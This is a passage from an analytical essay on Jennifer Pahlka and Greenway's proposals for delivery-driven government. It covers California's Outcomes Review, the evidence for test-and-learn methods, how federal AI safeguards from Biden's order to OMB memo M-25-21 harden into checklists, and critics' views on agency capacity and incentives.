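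Lasting funding also makes it easier for a weak team to survive, because the team doesn't have to justify itself when a project's money runs out. Pahlka and Greenway would start teams small and give them more money as they show results, which is how venture capital firms fund startups. But someone in government would then have to judge the results and be willing to stop funding a team.

### What overseers should ask

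Overseers mostly check whether a project is on time and within budget. Pahlka and Greenway object that this measures how well a planner predicted the future. They would rather Congress and inspectors general ask which risky assumptions a team has tested, how users reacted, and what the team will do differently as a result. Since civil servants' careers depend more on following procedure than on outcomes, a new funding model won't change much if auditors keep asking for the old kind of plan.

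The federal government has 74 inspectors general, and many feel obliged to list every departure from standard procedure, including ones they think were sensible. Agencies respond by stopping such departures. Pahlka and Greenway borrow a distinction from the Navy, whose nuclear submarine crews follow the checklist exactly in the back of the boat but use judgment in the front, where they navigate. They want inspectors general to recognize which kind of work they are reviewing. They also want members of Congress to praise officials who put outcomes first, since agencies now tend to hear from Congress only when something has gone wrong. In their view, very little of this needs new legislation.

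They would also like overseers to look at working systems, not just paperwork. When the Department of Veterans Affairs chooses contractors, it already asks them to carry out a task instead of describing how they would do it. But a demonstration can mislead people too. President Obama saw one of HealthCare.gov before the launch, and the site worked because nobody else was using it.

Getting officials to be honest is harder, because a team that tells a hostile committee what it has learned also reveals what went wrong. Pahlka and Greenway report that agencies' legislative affairs staff advise officials to answer Congress's written questions quickly and say nothing. They admit that their hopes for a better conversation may sound "enormously naive". They expect progress to start with programs that few people are fighting over. That is probably realistic, but it leaves out many of the laws that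 most need attention.

Judging teams by what they learn is also risky, because a failing team can always say that it is learning. Overseers would still need a measure of whether the program is helping anyone, and a deadline for it to do so.

### California's Outcomes Review

In their December 2024 report, Pahlka and Greenway described a state that hoped a yearly schedule of reviews would shift legislators' attention from new bills to existing laws. Members would announce which laws they were examining, hold roundtables, and finish with a bill to fix the problems, a suggestion for the executive branch, or a summary of what the law had achieved. The schedule imitated the passage of a bill so that reporters and advocates would know how to follow it.

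They didn't name the state, but California has since adopted something very similar. Robert Rivas, the speaker of the state Assembly, announced Outcomes Review in November 2025 in *Speaker Rivas Announces First-Of-Its-Kind ‘Outcomes Review’ Legislative Oversight Tool*. He later said it had been in development since the early days of his speakership, according to ABC 10's *California Assembly Democrats commit to improved accountability* (2026). So they probably meant California, though neither account confirms it.

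The process has three steps:

1. At the start of the session, members choose laws to review, in coordination with the Assembly's policy committees, and find partners to work with.
2. From the spring, they hold committee hearings and community meetings with people affected by the laws.
3. At the end of the legislative year, they publish findings and proposed improvements.

The speaker's office quotes Pahlka's newsletter, in which she called the idea "bold" and described it as an "intentional, structured process" for finding out whether laws do what they should. Rivas had also cut the number of bills each member could introduce from 50 to 35, partly to leave more time for this kind of work.

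Fifteen members took part in 2026. In an online tracker, Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas (2026) refers to 15 bills but lists 14 laws in 13 reviews. Tefu (2026), in *‘Passing a Law Isn’t The Finish Line’*, reports that the reviews found both successes and failures. Some of the clearest results, with the follow-up as it stood around August 2026, were these:

| Law | What the review found | Follow-up |
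|---|---|---|
| Telehealth (2019 and 2021) | Access to care had largely improved | Further changes planned |
| Community solar power (2022) | The program had produced no new projects | Bill to make the regulator revise it, pending |
| Mortgage relief after the Los Angeles fires (2025) | Some lenders weren't complying, and there was too little data on complaints | Two bills, pending |
| Moving homeowners from the FAIR Plan to private insurance (2020) | The clearinghouse for doing this wasn't working | Bill adding reporting and notice requirements, pending |

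The tracker lists nine follow-up bills. Six were waiting for a vote on the Senate floor and one had become law. The other two, on storing water underground, had stopped in the Senate Appropriations Committee, so identifying a problem did not guarantee that the legislature would pay to fix it.

The bill that became law extended legal protections in foster care. The governor signed it on July 16, only 16 days after the review's hearing, so it must already have been moving through the legislature. The review may have helped it pass, but it's hard to credit the hearing with the law.

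CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news site, reported that the members had volunteered and picked the laws themselves, often ones they had written. Rivas gave no specific criteria for the selection. A member who wrote a law may know it better than anyone, but also has a reason to blame its failures on the agency.

CalMatters also reported a dispute that shows how hard it can be to establish even simple facts. Gail Pellerin, reviewing her own law on foster family agencies, said the state's social services department had made no progress on a report the law required. The department replied that it had met the requirement by testifying at budget hearings.

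CalMatters' column *Assembly Speaker Rivas promises to scrutinize how California’s new laws work* (2025) warned that oversight hearings are often self-congratulatory. The findings on solar power and mortgage relief are better than that. But 14 laws is very few for a state that passes nearly 1,000 a year. That figure comes from CalMatters' *Most reports ordered by California’s Legislature this year are shown as missing* (2024), which also reported that agencies often submit the progress reports required by new laws late or not at all.

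Rivas made the program permanent in November 2026, according to *Speaker Rivas Expands First-in-Nation Outcomes Review Oversight Program, Releases Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). The next session will add 17 members and 21 laws, and at least one new reviewer is examining someone else's law. The Assembly's Office of Policy and Research now runs the program, which should help members who lack the staff for a thorough review, although a member of the majority leadership oversees that office.

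Unlike most of the practices described above, Outcomes Review gives legislators a regular way to learn what happened to their laws, but it is much slower than test-and-learn. Code for America distinguishes between using data as a compass, to steer a program while it is running, and as a grade, to judge it afterward. A 2026 hearing on a 2015 wage-theft law is closer to the second use.

### How good is the evidence?

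Pahlka told Mathematica that delivery-driven policy is a form of evidence-based policymaking, except that the evidence comes from the bottom up and in real time. She thinks researchers should take users' stories more seriously. An online benefits form at the Department of Veterans Affairs loaded only with a particular combination of Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader, which the department's own computers had and hardly any others did. Officials believed the form worked because it met all its requirements. A recording of a veteran named Dominic trying to use it persuaded them to fix it.

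One recording is enough to prove that a form is broken, but it can't show how many people a repair will help or whether teams that work this way usually do better than others.

Digital teams can compare two versions of a page with an A/B test, which shows each version to different users to see which does better. Pahlka described a dispute over one such test, which she thought involved a student loan form. The digital staff wanted to move everyone to the winning version straight away, while others wanted a thorough evaluation and in some cases academic peer review. She would like to find a middle ground. How much evaluation is needed probably depends on what is being tested, because a bad choice of button wording is easy to reverse, but a change to eligibility rules can do damage that takes months to show up.

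These tests can provide good evidence for particular changes. The case for the method as a whole is weaker because it rests on examples its supporters chose. Pahlka and Greenway don't count the iterative projects that failed or the waterfall projects that went well. They also cite the reopening of a collapsed section of Interstate 95 in under two weeks, the rapid development of Covid vaccines, and a website for ordering free Covid tests that launched in less than a month. All three were emergencies with strong political backing, which could explain much of the speed.

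Britain may eventually produce better evidence. In October 2024, its government announced a £100 million fund to develop new approaches to public services, including test-and-learn teams. Greenway had co-written a report urging the country's new leaders to work this way, so the fund shows that ministers took up the idea, but it doesn't show whether the idea works. They could test it by introducing the same change in some areas before others and comparing the results, including how many people got what they were owed and how long they waited.

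## Applying the approach to technology and AI law

Some AI laws tell government agencies how they may use the technology in their own work, for example when deciding who gets a benefit. Others tell companies what they must do when they build or sell it. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) notes that official documents on AI usually cover private companies as well as government, but says her concern is "exclusively the use of AI within government operations".

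Pahlka comes closest to discussing rules for companies when she talks about vendors. Pahlka (2024), in *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that few agencies can be confident they can access their own data, partly because contractors control it. She wanted government to write "the rules of the road" for its vendors. Those rules would be contract terms, so they would not bind companies that sell nothing to the government.

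In March 2025, Pahlka said on *Conversations with Tyler* that the country still had to sort out how AI companies and the government relate to each other, but she proposed no answer. In *Friction Is the Feature*, a 2026 interview in UX Magazine, she said that "deregulation" can mean freeing government to act or freeing companies to pollute, and that she would support some of it and not the rest. These remarks don't show what she thinks AI developers should have to do.

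### How a safeguard turns into a checklist

Pahlka starts with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, which set safeguards for agencies. She told the Senate that it struck a reasonable balance between encouragement and caution, but she worried that the cascade of rigidity would begin as agencies turned the order into their own memos.

Her precedent is the Federal Information Security Management Act, whose menu of about 300 security controls became a list that teams have to complete in full. In her essay, Pahlka explains that even a simple website needs signatures from several layers of management before launch. A team may persuade its own supervisor that controls 210 to 244 don't matter for its system, but the managers further up don't know the team and usually don't know the technology, so they would have to take a stranger's word. Compliance officers have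 good reason to insist on all 300, because if hackers get in, people will remember that somebody skipped some. As with the GPS service bus, any one of these people can block the team's plan. Everyone then has to pretend that completing the list makes the system fully secure.

Pahlka doesn't count how often this happens. The precedent is still relevant to AI because the people who approve an AI system often can't tell a serious risk from a trivial one. She describes how, as guidance on AI began to arrive, an official at a health data program told researchers that some programs sending data to the agency couldn't use "algorithms". An algorithm is any set of steps for a calculation, so the ban would have ruled out ordinary statistics. Someone eventually corrected the mistake.

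She also borrows an example from two law professors, Daniel Ho and Nicholas Bagley. The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. The order called for ways to appeal an AI's decision and to opt out of its use, and neither makes much sense for reading addresses. Pahlka thought the rules still seemed to cover this use, but she doesn't report that they stopped any mail.

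### Public consultation, from the order to the agency

The order also directed agencies to consult outside groups about their use of AI. It alluded to public hearings and to notice-and-comment rulemaking, the formal process in which an agency publishes a proposed regulation, collects comments and responds to them. Pahlka expects agencies to fall back on these familiar models. She cites a Government Accountability Office finding that notice-and-comment rulemaking takes four years on average. She thinks the process could take longer for AI, because many civil society groups oppose its use in government and officials would be extra careful with something new, and that the technology would be long out of date by the time it finished.

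Four years is probably too pessimistic, because that figure covers the whole process of writing a regulation, not just collecting comments. An agency could ask people about a single system in a few weeks.

Pahlka also worries about even a quick consultation. Draft guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) implied that agencies "must consider not deploying the AI" after negative feedback. To most readers, "consider" leaves the decision open, but an official who fears blame could treat one hostile comment as a reason to stop, whatever the team had done to reduce the risk.

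In *Jen Pahlka*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Pahlka recalls that she and Ho wrote to OMB while it was working on the guidance. OMB later clarified that negative feedback didn't automatically require an agency to end a system. Pahlka doesn't say whether the letter influenced this change. The revision is a little awkward for her argument because it shows that better wording can remove a problem before it reaches an agency. She replies that timid officials can still find a way to say no. She may be right, but she gives no example of public comments stopping an AI system.

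Her evidence is stronger on the requirement to study whether a system treats some groups unfairly. A 2021 order had already asked agencies for plans on racial equity. Two years later, researchers reviewed 25 agencies and found that 21 had reported serious trouble getting the data they needed. Much of the trouble came from the Privacy Act and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limit what agencies can collect. An agency that complies with these two older safeguards may therefore be unable to meet the AI requirement.

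### Why Pahlka puts skill first

Pahlka writes that "we need constraints on the use of AI," but she compares endlessly adjusting those constraints to perfecting the safety features of cars while nobody teaches people to drive.

Pahlka's best argument is that an agency needs staff who can keep testing an AI system after launch and recognize a bad result. In her testimony, she cited research showing that a medical AI developed on one hospital's patient data can perform very differently at another hospital, or as the patients change. Officials can't detect this when they approve a system before launch. An agency without such staff can follow every rule and still buy a tool that harms the public or solves no real problem.

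Pahlka has in mind product managers, data engineers and service designers who can use existing models. Few of them would need to know how to build a model, so government wouldn't have to match the $1 million signing bonuses that she said OpenAI was offering.

Hiring technical experts is still hard. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws in its software. When he applied for a job there, personnel staff couldn't match the programming languages on his résumé to the job description, and someone advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years first. Increasingly senior officials had to intervene before he got the job.

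Agencies also have to know what they would do with such people. California's unemployment agency had about 5,000 employees in 2020, and a colleague told Pahlka that none of them understood how its computer systems worked together. She writes that leaders in that position ask their vendors what AI could do for them, and the conversation turns to a new contract. She said on Conversations with Tyler that government will either hand more of its operations to companies or finally become able to run its own software.

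Pahlka argues that people matter more than rules by comparing two federal projects that, as far as she knew, didn't involve AI. The Internal Revenue Service assembled its own team to build a tax-filing tool, and 86 percent of the users it surveyed said the tool had raised their trust in the agency. The Department of Education relied on conventional contracts for its new student aid form and lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of income. The comparison gives her argument some support, but the tax tool was a pilot for people with low incomes, while the aid form had to serve the whole country at once.

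In *AI in government*, written for Niskanen, Lewis (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. She thinks agencies are interested enough in AI, but that rigid hierarchies and excessive risk management hold them back.

### The rules that replaced Biden's

President Trump revoked the Biden order at the start of his second term. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that this didn't undo what agencies had already done under the order, so on his third day in office he signed another order that began a review of the inherited policies. In April 2025 OMB replaced its Biden-era guidance with memo M-25-21.

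Brookings found the new guidance similar to the old. ML Strategies (2025), a government relations firm, said it removes requirements that might slow agencies down but keeps certain safeguards for civil rights and privacy.

The Biden guidance had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. The new memo merges them into one "high-impact" category, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI that reads envelopes is unlikely to meet that definition.

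Agencies have to test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them afterward and keep people able to intervene. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, they must also offer a remedy or appeal to anyone affected and stop using a system that doesn't comply. An agency can waive the minimum practices, but it has to publish the waiver and its reasons.

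Each agency still writes its own AI policy and compliance plan, so the cascade could start again from the new guidance. In 2024 Pahlka feared that the chief AI officers required by Biden's order would become another approval step for purchases. A fact sheet on the new guidance, quoted by MeriTalk, calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". That is closer to what she wanted, but an official who approves a harmful system will still take the blame.

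Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that federal use of AI has sped up in recent years, though a handful of large agencies account for most of it. So the safeguards haven't stopped AI use across government, as Pahlka feared they might, but they may have slowed it. The concentration in large agencies fits her view that capacity matters, although those agencies also have more work that AI could do.

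### Using AI to simplify the law

In her 2026 interviews, Pahlka talks more about using AI to cut back existing rules than about rules for AI. She had already raised the idea in her testimony, where she asked senators to have AI suggest much simpler rules, which they would then enact. She rejected using AI to navigate the accumulated rules on people's behalf, because government could then become so complex that algorithms dealt with each other and humans dropped out. Pentagon policy is as long as 100 copies of *War and Peace*, and she didn't want soldiers to need an AI to tell them when they could shoot.

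Pahlka's favorite example is unemployment insurance. When New Jersey legislators summoned a state commissioner over a backlog of claims during the pandemic, he brought boxes labeled as containing 7,119 pages of active regulations. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that politicians' willingness to cut such rules has not been tested, because nobody has shown them a shorter version.

AI can most easily find requirements that hardly anyone would defend. Pahlka told UX Magazine that her team at Recoding America was working with two states, which she wouldn't name, to find requirements such as unnecessary demands for ink signatures. Bain and Tsang (2024) argue that such requirements have piled up beyond what manual review can handle. Stanford researchers have since built a tool and used it to examine 500 million words of state law and show how fast reporting requirements had multiplied, according to Stanford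 HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026).

Pahlka also wants officials to use AI on "folk law", rules that people wrongly believe are law. The IRS still has many fax machines, and staff think a law prevents removing them. She suspects that a memo from the 1980s called for secure transmission and somebody decided this meant fax. A language model could search decades of documents for the source much faster than a lawyer. But an official with proof still needs other people to sign. Matthew Weaver traced the GPS requirement to its source without AI, and the service bus stayed.

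Contested rules are harder to deal with. Each may have some value even when together they make a program unworkable, and Pahlka hopes AI can help people see the trade-offs. However, she also told ChinaTalk that AI "can rewrite the law, but it cannot get that law passed." Legislators, she said, often agree on procedures because they can't agree on a goal. A shorter law would reopen that disagreement.

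Pahlka also worries that governments will lock in restrictions before they know what AI can do. Her example is a New York law that, as she describes it, forbids changing a public servant's job because of AI. She calls the law a terrible mistake and hopes that competition from neighboring states will force New York to reconsider.

A year earlier, on Conversations with Tyler, she had said that AI would probably displace some government workers, and that the aim should be to move people from paperwork to helping clients directly. Her host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that AI would soon judge cases better than humans and was already good at empathy. Pahlka said people still wanted to know they were dealing with a human, but admitted that the pace of progress was disrupting her thinking.

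### California and rules on companies

In *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, Siegel Singh (2026) argues that states are passing AI laws to protect consumers without having the experts to carry them out. She thinks states are well placed to experiment, because they have short legislative cycles and can use sunset provisions, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. But even a well-written law may protect nobody if the staff responsible for it lack time and expertise.

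Her main case, however, is California's Assembly Bill 302, a 2023 law about the state's own use of AI. It required the technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system in use at state agencies. The department polled agencies in two emails and reported that there were none. Siegel Singh points to several systems that seem to contradict this, including an algorithm that scores unemployment claims for likely fraud. Some of her other examples, such as a chatbot for students seeking financial aid, are less clearly high-risk, but the fraud-scoring algorithm alone makes the department's report hard to believe.

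The case supports Pahlka's point about skill but goes against her account of how rules drift. She predicts that agencies will apply AI safeguards too strictly, but California applied this one so loosely that it produced nothing useful. Incentives may explain the difference, since approving a risky system can damage an official's career, while carelessly answering an email probably won't.

A regulator of AI companies would need staff who could judge whether a company's safety tests were meaningful, even though the company would know far more about its product than they did. Neither Siegel Singh nor Pahlka works through a law that would require such judgments. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that government should avoid overregulation in the short term while it builds the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. The danger is that the need could arise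 before government has built that ability. Pahlka has not endorsed this strategy.

### Protecting people from automated decisions

Many critics think government needs firmer safeguards on its own use of AI. Sill's *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (2026) calls for clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability wherever agencies or their vendors use AI. The Federation of American Scientists says in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) that too many state leaders work out how to introduce AI before deciding whether to use it. Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

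Pahlka answers that the existing system already treats people badly. She testified that one in six decisions on eligibility for SNAP food benefits was substantively wrong, that the share rose to 44 percent when procedural errors were included, and that people in other backlogs had no decision at all. Those figures are a good reason to try something new, but they don't show that AI would do better. A faulty algorithm can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases before anyone notices.

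Skilled staff might catch the mistake, but a person who has wrongly lost a benefit needs a way to appeal in the meantime. Pahlka's remarks on fraud show how hard it is to stop false claims without harming honest claimants. She told UX Magazine that during the pandemic, fraud checks in unemployment insurance kept legitimate claimants from their money without preventing fraud. She also complained that agencies often have little power to stop a payment they suspect is fraudulent, and that a court may order them to keep paying while it decides. Continued payments are expensive when the suspicion is correct, but they may help an honest claimant pay the rent when software has flagged them by mistake.

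Her argument also works best for agencies that want to serve the public. Brown (2026) contends in *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* that AI is making government less transparent and less accountable under leaders who oppose democracy. If Brown is right about the leaders, more capable agencies could do more harm. Pahlka acknowledges that politicians sometimes want a program to work badly, as she says of the new work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. People most need rules that a court will enforce when an agency does not want to serve them, even if the same rules slow down better agencies.

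### Capacity without better incentives

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist Broughel (2026) doubts that making agencies more capable will make them more effective. He was responding to Nick Caputo of Johns Hopkins University, not Pahlka, but the objection also applies to her argument. Broughel thinks Caputo describes what agencies could do with AI but leaves out what their officials want. If officials have already made up their minds, AI will help them write a better-looking justification for the same decision.

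Broughel's example is notice-and-comment rulemaking. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 program offices, almost all said that comments had led to some substantive change in their rules. Writing a detailed comment used to take money and knowledge, so the agency could infer that the sender had something at stake. With AI, people can produce such comments for almost nothing. Even before that, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fake, according to the New York attorney general. Broughel warns that agencies may start to discount all comments, and that people with real knowledge will then have no reason to send any.

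This strengthens Pahlka's doubts about formal consultation. It is also a reason to test a system on real applicants, since they can't be mass-generated. But testing won't help if officials have no reason to act on the results.

Pahlka agrees that incentives matter, and she and Broughel both want agencies to answer for outcomes. On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen told her that outcomes are slow and hard to measure, so accountability for them turns back into accountability for process, even in successful companies. She agreed that this happens in government. She also cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target, and said agencies should change their targets quickly when they stop being useful. But officials who can change their own targets can pick ones they will surely meet, so someone outside the agency would have to check the changes.

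Caputo replies to Broughel that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to oversee agency decisions directly, which might give officials better incentives. He accepts that more capable agencies may not be more accountable and that legal reforms are probably necessary. Outsiders using AI would also face the problem Broughel raises about the agencies themselves, because an agency's recorded reasons may not be the ones that drove its decision.
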